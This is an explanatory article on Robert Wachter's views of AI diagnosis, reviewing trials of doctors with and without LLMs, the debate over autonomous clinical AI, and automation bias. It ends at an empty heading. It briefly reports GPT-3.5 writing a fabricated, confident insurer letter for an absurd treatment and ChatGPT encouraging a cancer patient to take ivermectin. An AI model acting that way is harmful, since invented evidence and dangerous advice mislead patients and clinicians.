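# Robert Wachter on AI diagnosis, automation bias and physician deskilling

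## Who is Robert Wachter, and what does he think AI can do for diagnosis?

Robert Wachter is an American physician and author who chairs the Department of Medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). He writes about how computers change medical care, and lately about large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT that learn from text and answer questions in ordinary language. Wachter thinks that LLMs already help doctors to diagnose. He also doubts that a doctor who reviews their answers will reliably catch the mistakes, and he fears that young doctors who rely on them may never learn to diagnose. The first two views are hard to reconcile, because the first is a reason for doctors to use LLMs and the second implies that the usual safeguard is weak.

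Wachter is known for his work in hospital medicine. He coined the word "hospitalist" in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in the 1990s for a doctor who specialises in looking after hospital patients. He also works on patient safety, the study of how medical care injures people and how to prevent it, and in 2004 he received the Eisenberg Award, the leading American honour in that field. In KFF's *AI* (2026), a podcast interview by a health-policy organisation, he recalled that when he chaired a patient safety committee, the hospital would put a fix in place after a bad error but seldom checked a year later whether it still worked.

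He has written two books on medicine and computers for general readers. *The Digital Doctor* (2015) is about the move from paper to electronic records. For *A Giant Leap*, which came out in February 2026, he spent 18 months reporting on AI and interviewed about 110 people.

### What a diagnosis involves

A diagnosis starts with gathering facts. When a patient mentions a headache, the doctor asks which part of the head hurts, whether the neck hurts too and whether bright light is painful. An examination and old records add more facts. Most of these turn out not to matter. The doctor condenses the rest into a short summary, which clinicians call a problem representation, and uses it to draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms and findings. Tests then make some of these conditions more likely and rule out others, and a surprising result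 may lead the doctor to rewrite the summary.

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists built programs to diagnose disease. The programs failed, and the field lay mostly dormant for twenty years. Wachter told Alex Smith in *Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Medicine*, a 2024 episode of GeriPal, a podcast on the care of older people, that he had interviewed several of the field's founders. They had picked diagnosis because it was the most interesting problem, though he thinks it was also the hardest.

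Until 2022 a doctor with a question about a case could turn to Google or to UpToDate, an online reference work that specialists write and revise. Both work well for a question about one thing, such as the usual dose of a drug, but patients are rarely that simple. When Wachter returned to the podcast for GeriPal's *AI and Healthcare* (2026), he gave the example of an 80-year-old man with Waldenström's macroglobulinaemia, a rare blood cancer, who comes in with a fever, abnormal liver tests and badly impaired kidneys. No UpToDate chapter covers that combination, and Wachter told Smith that UpToDate "will choke on it". An LLM can take the whole description at once, in the doctor's own shorthand, and write an answer about that combination of facts. The doctor can then object or ask a follow-up question.

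The same holds for treatment. In KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), Wachter describes an 82-year-old with a blood clot in the lung who has weak kidneys, weighs 243 pounds and bled from the gut three years earlier. A blood thinner would treat the clot but could cause another bleed, and the patient's kidneys and weight both affect the dose. Wachter says an LLM's answer about how to treat such a patient is not very different from a colleague's.

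Wachter thinks the older tools still have some advantages. An expert who writes a chapter for UpToDate can tell good studies from poor ones, and he is unsure whether an LLM that searches the literature can. UpToDate has since built its own LLM interface.

### From disappointment to optimism

Wachter once expected the electronic health record, the software in which hospitals keep notes, test results and prescriptions, to end illegible handwriting and suggest the right diagnosis or treatment. American hospitals adopted it after the federal government paid them to, and *The Digital Doctor* is his account of what went wrong. Doctors typed instead of looking at their patients. Insurers and quality inspectors could watch a doctor's work in real time, and they demanded more box-ticking. Patients could see results such as low magnesium but didn't know what they meant, so they wrote to ask, and a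 doctor might face a hundred messages after a day in clinic.

Electronic records gave doctors almost no help with clinical thinking. In an interview for *'We Can't Afford All These Humans'* (Walker and Gorenstein, 2026), Wachter called them "big digital storage cabinets". Much of their content was narrative, and no software of the time could make sense of a doctor's note. He now regards electronic records as a foundation that medicine needed before any cleverer tool could work. He also learned about the "productivity paradox", in which a new technology yields little until an organisation rearranges its work around it. He told Tradeoffs that this often takes a decade or two.

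He was not an early enthusiast for AI either. In 2019 he and Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and health-policy scholar, wrote in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, that they doubted predictive algorithms would change what patients or clinicians do. He later explained that a doctor who already puts a patient's risk at 20 to 30 per cent may gain little from learning that it is 22.7 per cent.

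Wachter says he changed his mind on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. He told KevinMD that a day earlier he could not even have imagined a better search engine than Google. Now he could ask questions and get answers in plain English, and he thought the tool might finally deliver what the electronic record had not. He gave this account in 2026, with hindsight, but in April 2024 he had already described a "Holy cow" moment on first trying GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

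In April 2024, Wachter said he was much more excited than scared about AI over the short to medium term, particularly in health care. He said he had no idea about the long term, and he worried about misinformation, unemployment and malicious users. This was a more definite position than Smith suggested when he later described the Wachter of that time as "on the fence". Wachter also told a story about hallucinations, the fluent inventions that LLMs sometimes produce. Sarah Murray, UCSF's chief health AI officer, had asked GPT-3.5 to write to an insurer requesting a blood thinner for a patient with insomnia, an absurd treatment. The model produced a polished letter that described growing support in the literature. Six months later she gave GPT-4 the same request, and it refused.

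In his second GeriPal interview, recorded at the end of 2025, Wachter called himself "quite optimistic" and thought he had probably been only slightly optimistic in 2024. Hallucinations had become much rarer, and hospitals were starting with useful, low-risk tools such as AI scribes, which turn a recorded conversation with a patient into a clinical note. He was also optimistic because he thinks American health care is so broken that "we can't get much worse".

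Wachter has kept raising his estimate of what AI will eventually do. Before the book appeared, he told Ford in *Is AI the Cure for Health Care's Biggest Challenges?* that judgment was one of the biggest hurdles and that AI had not cleared it. By September 2026, in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) accepted that AI will ultimately construct an accurate problem representation from a messy, real-world case, a task many doctors had until recently assumed would remain human. He now bases his case for physicians on what they offer patients beyond diagnosing them and choosing their treatment.

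### The curbside consult

Wachter, a generalist, used to seek out a couple of curbside consults each morning on the wards. A curbside consult is an informal question to a specialist about a case that does not need a full referral. In *Stop Worrying, and Let A.I. Help Save Your Life*, his *New York Times* essay of 19 January 2026, he wrote that he now gets far more of them, from AI. He told Smith that the number was probably five times what it had been. He mostly uses OpenEvidence, an LLM tool for physicians that searches medical studies and guidelines and lists its references, and sometimes ChatGPT or Google's Gemini.

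Wachter gave KFF the example of an 82-year-old with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a slow-growing cancer of the white blood cells. The patient has a fever, a high white count, shortness of breath and a creatinine of 1.7, a sign that the kidneys are filtering poorly. Wachter takes out his phone and, following privacy rules, asks an AI tool what is going on. The case is difficult because the findings could have more than one cause. Pneumonia would explain the fever, the breathlessness and the white count, but the leukaemia can raise the white count by itself. It also weakens the immune system, so unusual infections are possible. An infectious-disease specialist keeps all this in mind, but a generalist may want a reminder.

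By the time he asks, however, Wachter has done much of the diagnosis himself. He has picked a few facts from a long record, and his question is already a problem representation. His experience is therefore good evidence that an LLM can help list possible causes, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle a patient whose facts nobody has sorted. He expects that to change once the software can read the whole record. It might then alert him, without being asked, that a patient with supposed pneumonia still has a fever on day six, when nearly all similar patients' fevers had gone.

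*The Washington Post* also had him review ChatGPT's answers in 12 cases where patients, rather than doctors, had asked for advice. Some answers were exactly what he would have said, and one was better than his own would have been. Others were dangerous, including one that encouraged a patient with testicular cancer to go ahead with ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug.

Wachter also carefully reviews AI's answers to his own questions before acting on them. He concedes in the essay that they lack the nuance of his favourite haematologist's advice and that "on rare occasions, they're just plain wrong". He told KFF that the first two diagnoses on a list may be clever ones he had not considered, while the third is crazy and he ignores it.

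This makes Wachter the "human in the loop", the person who must review or approve what the AI proposes before it takes effect. Any such arrangement is vulnerable to automation bias and deskilling. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Deskilling is a clinician's loss of a skill through relying on a tool. Wachter raised both hazards with Smith in 2024, so he does not recommend his own habit as a complete safety system.

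In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *A Bad Case of Hype-itis* (2026), a podcast episode about the essay, University of Washington linguist Emily Bender also pointed out that a doctor who reviews an AI's output is not reviewing the possibilities it left out. This is a serious problem for a doctor who consults the AI before thinking about the case, but it matters less if the doctor lists possible diagnoses first, as Wachter tells his trainees to do.

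OpenEvidence figures largely in Wachter's account. He told Smith that he has no relationship with the company, although a former resident and faculty member of his department helps to run it. He sits on the board of The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, which has a stake in who pays when AI makes a mistake. In 2007 he served on the advisory board of Google Health, until Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, dissolved it, saying the problem was too hard. The technology investor Vinod Khosla wrote a blurb for *A Giant Leap*. Khosla later wrote *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* with Emanuel and two others, disputing Wachter's view of the physician's role. Wachter worries about commercial influence on AI tools. OpenEvidence is free to doctors because it carries advertising, and he can imagine sponsored treatments appearing beside the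 recommended ones.

### Better than the alternative

In the *New York Times* essay, Wachter mainly argues that AI should only have to do better than existing care. He thinks people who would keep a technology that makes mistakes out of high-stakes medicine, either altogether or until tight regulation is in force, are setting an impossibly high bar, "far higher than the one we set for ourselves as doctors". He closes with a saying that he elsewhere credits to Joe Biden: "Don't compare me to the Almighty, compare me to the alternative."

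Wachter considers the alternative to AI poor. He told KFF that in San Francisco it is nearly impossible to find a new primary care doctor, and that a therapist with openings charges about $300 an hour, while a chatbot costs $20 a month. He also thinks publicity distorts the comparison, much as robotaxi crashes get news coverage that ordinary crashes seldom do. He expects medical AI to kill someone eventually, and he wants hospitals to be able to show by then that the old system would have killed more people in the same situation. He therefore wants hospitals to "walk before you run" by using AI for paperwork before the higher-stakes work of diagnosis and treatment.

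Bender and her co-host Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, rejected nearly all of this on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. They noted that Wachter recommends starting with paperwork but opens his essay by using AI for diagnosis. Wachter has a partial answer. He told KFF that a doctor who consults AI on a phone, much as he would a textbook, runs less risk than a hospital that builds AI suggestions into the medical record. Their deeper complaint is about accountability. Hanna argued that someone can be held responsible when a doctor misdiagnoses, but not when a chatbot does. Wachter's practice keeps the doctor responsible, but that protects the patient only to the extent that the doctor catches the AI's errors. Bender also asked why the alternative to AI must stay so bad when the money could go towards giving clinicians more time with patients.

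The principle of comparing AI with existing care is hard to fault, but it is difficult to apply because the alternative differs from patient to patient. For someone who cannot get an appointment, it may be a Google search, while for the 82-year-old at UCSF it is a specialist down the corridor, whose answer Wachter would expect to be more nuanced. The comparison favours AI most strongly where no doctor is available, which is also where the user is least able to recognise a bad answer. It also requires numbers, and Wachter's remark that AI's input is "virtually always useful" is one experienced doctor's impression. In the same essay, he asks for frameworks to compare the error rates of doctors alone with those of care that uses AI. Studies that compare AI with doctors supply some of those figures.

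### When no clinician checks

Wachter is stricter about AI that works without a doctor. In The New York Times, he asks for close vetting of any AI "designed to act autonomously, without clinician supervision". He wants the same for AI inside CT scanners, insulin pumps and surgical robots, where a mistake can be catastrophic and a physician has little way to validate the result. For tools that patients use on their own for diagnosis or psychotherapy, he wants regulations to ensure they are accurate and effective. This is consistent with his tolerance for error in the curbside consult, which depends on a doctor checking the answer before it affects the patient.

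With Emanuel and the health-policy researcher Alon Bergman, he has since endorsed licensing and supervising clinical AI like a human clinician, as Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* reports. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Hodges, 2026) reproduces the opening of their article. The three define autonomous clinical AI as agents that make decisions about care independently, "without per-case clinician review", and they expect the shortage of clinicians to create urgent demand for it.

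Wachter is open to using such systems in medicine. Utah has allowed one company's AI to renew prescriptions without a physician's supervision, and he told KFF that he thought this was great and worth testing. The scheme covers a limited set of less dangerous drugs, and a patient who reports a reaction goes to a doctor. He could see AI managing cholesterol in a similar way. He is much less sure who should vet these tools. He thinks the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs and medical devices, is the wrong body to judge software that advises on decisions, and that it could not examine a thousand such tools anyway. He gave regulation a chapter in *A Giant Leap* and concluded that the problem is hard and calls for creativity, which he told KFF meant "I have no idea".

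## What does Wachter make of studies in which AI alone beat doctors using it?

When Wachter asks an AI tool about a patient and then reviews its answer, he assumes that together they will do better than either would alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran an early test of that assumption and found evidence against it.

The trial took place in November and December 2023 with 50 American doctors, most of them in internal medicine. About half were residents, who are still in specialist training. Twenty-five doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as UpToDate and Google, and the other 25 had only the usual resources. Each had an hour to work through up to six clinical vignettes, which are written cases in which someone has already selected and ordered the relevant facts. The cases came from real patients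 but had never been publicly released, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The researchers also replaced giveaway terms with descriptions, changing "livedo reticularis", for example, to a purple, red, lacy rash.

For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in awarded points for every part, so a doctor could earn many of the points without naming the right disease. The diagnostic reasoning score was the percentage of possible points a doctor earned.

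The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and between cases, the gap was 2 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the result is consistent with either a modest benefit or none. The researchers also ran the six cases through GPT-4 three times without a doctor, and its median score was 92 per cent. After adjustment, it scored an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors who had no access to it, though the interval was wide, from 2 to 30 points.

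### Why access helped so little

The doctors in the GPT-4 group had a tool that could score 92 per cent. Either they never got its best answer, or they saw a good answer and did not adopt it.

Goh and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while the doctors got no training, and 16 of the 25 in the GPT-4 group used such chatbots less than once a month. Every doctor consulted GPT-4, according to the surviving chat logs, but the researchers did not report how many typed short queries, as they would into a search engine, or how many kept their first diagnosis after GPT-4 contradicted it. The scoring may also explain part of the gap, because it rewards complete written lists, which an LLM produces without effort, and the doctors spent only about nine minutes on a case.

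Lessons in prompting would help a doctor who asks poor questions but would do little for one who rejects good answers. For the second problem, Goh and colleagues suggest a chatbot that points out findings that do not fit the doctor's diagnosis. The timing of advice may matter too. They cite a 2015 trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues, with computer-simulated patients, in which family doctors were more accurate when a program offered suggestions early. That result predates LLMs, but it seems to conflict with Wachter's advice that trainees list their own possibilities before they consult AI.

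Goh and colleagues warned against concluding that LLMs should diagnose without a doctor's oversight. Clinicians had chosen and summarised the facts in every vignette, so the trial did not test whether GPT-4 could interview a patient or decide what to look for.

### Newer models and mixed teams

GPT-4 is now an old model. In *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (The Conversation, 2026), Andrew Parsons, one of the trial's authors, describes a study from April 2026 that tested OpenAI's o1. The model reached 78 per cent accuracy on complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and beat experienced doctors at diagnosing real emergency-room patients. Parsons still thinks doctors are better at management, which means deciding what to do once the diagnosis is known, but that lead may not last. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, Topol (2026) reported in June on two new systems,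 one from Germany and one from Google, that produce whole care plans.

Some comparisons make the AI look better than it is. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a Microsoft system that was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, and at lower cost. But the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, all of which Wachter has on his ward rounds.

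Only a study with three arms (doctor, AI and both together) bears directly on his habit. McDuff and colleagues published one in *Nature* in 2025, using 302 case reports and a fine-tuned Google model. Doctors working alone included the right diagnosis in a list of ten 44.4 per cent of the time. The figure was 51.7 per cent for doctors using the model and 59.1 per cent for the model alone. Goh led another trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, that tested 92 doctors on management decisions. Doctors scored 35.7 per cent alone and 43.0 per cent with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 per cent.

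Access to AI made almost no difference to doctors' performance in the first Goh trial. It closed about half the gap between doctors and AI alone in the McDuff study, and nearly all of it in the second Goh trial. Doctors using AI did not outperform AI alone in any of the three studies. Wachter can fairly say that AI usually makes doctors better, while his critics can cite the same results to say that doctors have not yet improved on what AI does alone. Both claims can be true, and which one matters depends on whether the patient could have had the AI without the doctor.

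### Wachter's "dyad"

Wachter has discussed the general finding, not a particular trial. In an interview for Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on a Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he asked what would follow if studies showed that the human in the loop "degrades the overall performance of the dyad", meaning the doctor and the AI as a pair. He also posed two other hypotheticals, one in which seeing a human costs $500 and the AI is free, and one in which the human has no appointment for a month.

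Wachter did not answer these questions. He admitted to "rooting for the humans" and expects that people with a serious or complex illness will value a human relationship, but he thinks medicine has to test that belief. In the same interview he argued against requiring a doctor for everything. He cited an estimate that a primary care doctor would need 27 hours a day to deliver all recommended preventive care, before seeing anyone who was ill. If AI can correctly diagnose high blood pressure or a urinary tract infection, he sees little reason to make the patient visit a doctor for the prescription.

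Wachter therefore defends keeping a human in the loop for complicated or frightening illness, not as a principle, and he accepts that evidence could disprove its value even in those cases.

### The argument for leaving the doctor out

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and his son Neal argued in *JAMA* that the evidence already suggested AI alone would provide better care than doctors aided by AI in cognitive work, which covers taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* names Wachter and disputes the prediction in his book *A Giant Leap* that doctors aided by AI would provide the highest tier of care and that AI alone would be medicine's "economy class". Wachter had sent the book's manuscript to Emanuel, his sometime co-author, who says it started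 him thinking about AI in medicine. Emanuel and Baker-Butler then reviewed the studies published since January 2024 that compared doctors with AI.

The essay's main evidence about teams is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to a summary in Medical Economics, pairing humans with AI improved results when the humans alone were better than the AI, but made results worse than the AI's own when the AI was better. The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. This finding is weaker because it would also hold if the teams only matched the AI.

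The paper attributes these results partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject or override a machine's advice even when that advice is more accurate. About three-quarters of the studies on the subject have found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The paper gives deskilling as a second reason, since doctors who rely on AI may become worse at checking it.

A doctor who checks an AI's answers can make the results worse. Suppose the AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and the doctor wrongly overrules it in 5 per cent of those. That loses 45 correct answers, so the doctor must correct at least 45 of the AI's 100 errors to break even. If the AI improves to 980 correct and the doctor still wrongly overrules 5 per cent of them, the doctor loses 49 correct answers and has only 20 errors to fix, so the score falls even if the doctor catches every one. But this calculation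 treats all errors as equal. A doctor who needlessly changes the treatment of a few rashes and stops one fatal prescription may still be worth having, and an average score would not show that.

The essay's forecast, that autonomous AI will be ready by 2030 for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows, is more cautious than its title. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations and that a few recent studies still found doctors equal to AI or better. *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (Emanuel, 2026) makes the narrower claim in its headline. There are also practical obstacles. The medical reference service epocrates notes that insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician and that liability law assumes a supervising human.

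Two of the essay's authors stand to gain if they are right. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* attacked the journal for publishing them on this subject at all. The conflict of interest is a good reason to check how the essay selects its studies, but it doesn't affect whether the 106 experiments were sound.

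The American Medical Association objected on other grounds. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, he also complained to *Wired* that some of the cited studies were simulations and some contradicted the essay's conclusion. Emanuel replied that the essay is a forecast for four years ahead. That answers a complaint about what AI can do today, but simulations are also weak evidence for a forecast about real patients.

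### Do patients know which facts matter?

Wachter responded in August with a post called *On Straw Men and Doormen*, and published Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply in his own newsletter on 2 September. They quote him as agreeing with their main premise: "Given a curated set of facts, AI will often outperform humans", and doctors who intervene "may sometimes get in the way".

His first objection is to the word "curated". His opponents quote him as saying that patients usually don't know which elements of a case are important, so a doctor has to ask questions to draw them out. He had made the same point to Health Populi in February. A patient may have a hundred facts and no way of knowing that one old illness or one current medicine is the one that matters.

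To support this, Wachter cited a 2026 Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, in which AI did substantially worse at diagnosis when lay people described the case than when it received the clinical vignette. Emanuel and Baker-Butler call it "just a bad study" because the lay people were passing on someone else's case rather than describing their own illness. One of them turned "the worst headache" of a patient's life, a phrase that should alarm any doctor, into a "bad headache". Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that a patient who actually had that headache would have called it the worst of their life.

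The objection that the participants were poor stand-ins for patients is right, at least for symptoms a patient can feel. It is weaker against Wachter's claim, which is about relevance. The participants started from a written case whose author had already chosen what to include, whereas a real patient has to choose from all hundred facts. People also often describe someone else's illness to a chatbot. Parsons opens his article with a father typing in his toddler's fever and sore ear, which puts him in much the same position as the Oxford participants.

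The better reply to Wachter is that AI can ask the questions itself. Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) interviewed actors playing patients in 159 simulated consultations, and specialist doctors compared its interviews with those of physicians. According to Emanuel and Baker-Butler, the specialists rated AMIE favourably 97 per cent of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint, against 50 per cent for the physicians. For past medical history the figures were 85 and 50 per cent, and for medicines 68 and 45 per cent. This is serious evidence against the idea that only a doctor can take a good history. It is weaker evidence that AI can tell which details are relevant, because an actor works from a prepared case and doesn't have decades of unrelated ailments to report.

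The study that comes closest to answering Wachter used real patients. Zeltzer and colleagues, in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, examined 461 visits in which an AI held a structured online chat with the patient and then recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's recommendation saw the patient and made their own. Emanuel and Baker-Butler report that the physicians' recommendations were worse. The AI worked from uncurated cases, so the result counts against Wachter's view that its advantage is limited to curated facts. But the physicians may not have read the AI's advice, and Goh's trial showed how little access alone may achieve. Patients who can complete an online chat are also likely to be less ill, and to have simpler histories, than the people on Wachter's wards, so one such study cannot settle how AI would do with an 82-year-old who has leukaemia, a fever and failing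 kidneys.

Wachter no longer treats this as a permanent barrier, as his September concession on problem representation shows. He was already moving toward this view in February, when he told Health Populi that a blank chat box was not enough and that tools for patients would have to ask questions as a doctor does. He and Emanuel now disagree mainly about timing on this point.

### The doorman

Wachter's second objection would apply even if AI took perfect histories. It uses a story from *Alchemy*, a 2019 book by the advertising executive Rory Sutherland. As Bloom retells the story in *The Doorman Fallacy*, a consultant notices that a luxury hotel pays its doorman $40,000 a year to open a door, and recommends an automatic one. The hotel saves the salary but finds out too late that the doorman did other useful work. Kinkead's *AI and the Hotel Doorman* quotes Sutherland's list of that work,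 which includes hailing taxis, keeping the entrance safe and recognising regular guests.

Diagnosing and choosing a treatment are only part of a doctor's job. Wachter describes the rest at the end of *A Giant Leap*, where he writes that "there will always be a need for a human guide" who notices fears the patient has not voiced, coordinates the other staff and helps the patient through the bureaucracy. He thinks the *JAMA* paper gives all this "short shrift".

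Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman costs a hotel only money, whereas doctors make deadly mistakes. They cite an estimate of 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and studies in which 15 to 35 per cent of older people living at home were prescribed drugs considered inappropriate for their age. Keeping the doctor in the loop, they say, is like choosing a car with automatic safety features over a driverless Waymo, even though the car with a driver kills 70 per cent more people.

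These figures show that doctors err often, but they do not show how many of those errors an autonomous AI would avoid. The comparison with cars also gives a reason for caution. Wachter rides in a Waymo about once a week and sometimes naps in the back. He told KevinMD that he trusts it because the company first drove millions of miles with a human at the wheel, watching for mistakes. Autonomous medicine has no such record yet, and collecting one would mean keeping doctors involved for a while, even if that made diagnosis somewhat less accurate.

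The reply also assumes that a doctor who stays will keep overruling the AI. A hospital could let the AI diagnose and keep the doctor to explain the result, talk through the choices and notice when the patient is terrified. That would preserve most of what Wachter values without the errors that worry Emanuel, provided the doctor can do the rest well without making the diagnosis, but neither side has produced evidence on whether that is possible.

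Wachter is not sure how much patients value the rest. When KevinMD's host called the relationship between doctor and patient sacred, Wachter said he feels the same way but has learned to distrust the feeling because it flatters doctors. He pointed out that nobody thought bank tellers or travel agents were sacred, and that many customers left them once software was cheaper and easier. He expects patients to decide for themselves whether to do the same with doctors.

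## Why does he doubt that a human in the loop will catch AI's errors?

Emanuel wants doctors out of the loop partly because they overrule good advice, whereas Wachter worries that they accept bad advice. His worry goes back to a 2013 drug overdose at his own hospital, which he reconstructed in *The Digital Doctor*.

### Thirty-nine pills

Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, was in UCSF's children's hospital for a colonoscopy. That evening he was due one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic. *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015) describes how the order went wrong. A pharmacist asked the resident to change her first entry to 160 mg, which is one tablet. She typed 160, but the software had kept the unit from the earlier order, milligrams per kilogram of body weight. It therefore recorded 160 mg for every kilogram the boy weighed,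 a total of 38½ tablets.

The hospital had several safeguards against such an order. The software flagged the dose as excessive more than once, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare*, but each time someone kept it because they trusted the electronic record. Hospital staff see so many warnings that they start to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. In the book's chapter *The Pharmacist*, Wachter explains that a pharmacist also had to approve every order before a nurse could act on it, but this one got through and a robot then processed it.

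The last safeguard was the nurse, Brooke Levitt, who had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar ward. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), the dose seemed like a lot to her, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the computer confirmed that the dose was 39 pills. She thought the boy might be on some kind of research programme and gave him the pills. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, though he eventually recovered.

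Levitt's doubts were justified, but the barcode scan settled them. The scan checked the pills against the order in the computer. Since the order was wrong, the scan could not reveal the error, but it looked to Levitt like independent confirmation.

Wachter attended the hospital's inquiry a few weeks later. "My jaw just fell and fell", he recalled in The Hospitalist's *Bob Wachter's New Book Examines Healthcare in Digital Age*. He partly blamed a glitchy computer system but thought the larger problem was how people and computers work together. In *The Nurse*, the chapter about Levitt, he writes that automation bias can make people discount other sources of information, "including our eyes and ears". He told GBH that people defer to technology because they are "so used to it being righter than we are".

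He did not want hospitals to go back to paper, and said in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) that patients were far safer with computers than without them. This makes the problem harder to solve, because a nurse who defers to the computer is usually right.

### Why attention fades

Eleven years after the overdose, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) made a similar argument about AI in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*. They warn against relying too heavily on human oversight to keep AI safe, because human watchfulness is unreliable. They recommend designing tools and procedures that make clinicians' vigilance more effective.

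Psychologists studied this problem in other automated systems long before doctors had LLMs. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on the quality of care, describes "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones. People who rarely find an error gradually become less alert, an effect called vigilance decrement. Suppose a doctor checks 20 answers a day from an AI that is right 98 per cent of the time. The doctor will see about one mistake every two and a half days, and it may look just like the correct answers.

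Time pressure makes this worse. Hospitals often buy AI to save effort, and a doctor who checks every answer thoroughly loses much of that saving. AHRQ also warns that a plausible suggestion can stop a doctor from considering less common diagnoses, and that doctors may check an answer less carefully when it matches their own suspicion.

AI may also lead doctors to trust alerts too readily, whereas the usual problem is that they dismiss them. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a study of junior doctors in Australia, suggests that busy doctors might accept AI alerts automatically because the alerts are usually right. This is conjecture, since the doctors in the study had used only older kinds of alert. In Garcia's case, staff made both mistakes, dismissing the warnings and trusting the order.

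Another risk, Wachter told Health Populi, is that people may grant LLMs "undue trustworthiness" because no earlier technology has acted so much like a human. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

### Testing doctors with wrong advice

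Qazi and colleagues planted errors in an LLM's advice to see whether doctors would catch them. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six clinical vignettes and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half were offered the model's unaltered advice, and the other half were offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

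Doctors offered sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those offered flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval, 8 to 20). Doctors offered sound advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those offered flawed advice.

These averages probably understate the damage from a wrong answer, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the whole gap came from the other three cases, where the share of correct first choices must have fallen from about 90 per cent to about 62 per cent.

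The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training helps. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether these doctors would have done better alone. Its AI was wrong in half of all cases, which makes it a poor model of a good assistant. Frequent errors do more damage in total, but they also give doctors much more reason to become suspicious than an AI that errs once in 50 cases would.

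An earlier experiment with mammograms gave radiologists time to trust the suggestions before any were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Experience gave some protection, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The researchers had simulated the AI, and its suggestions were ratings on a scale, so the figures may not apply to an LLM that answers in prose.

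One possible remedy is to make doctors record their own judgment before they see the AI's, much as Wachter asks of his trainees, though when the two differ, the doctor still has to work out which is wrong. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports that this technique, known as cognitive forcing, did not make physicians better at overseeing the AI in an experiment. The researchers want to test it in more realistic conditions.

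Evidence from real consultations is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which a chatbot called PreA assisted some consultations. If doctors had copied its assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors who worked without it. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, though the notes might also have matched because the chatbot's assessments were mostly the same as the doctors' own. The comparison also does not show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

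### When review lowers accuracy

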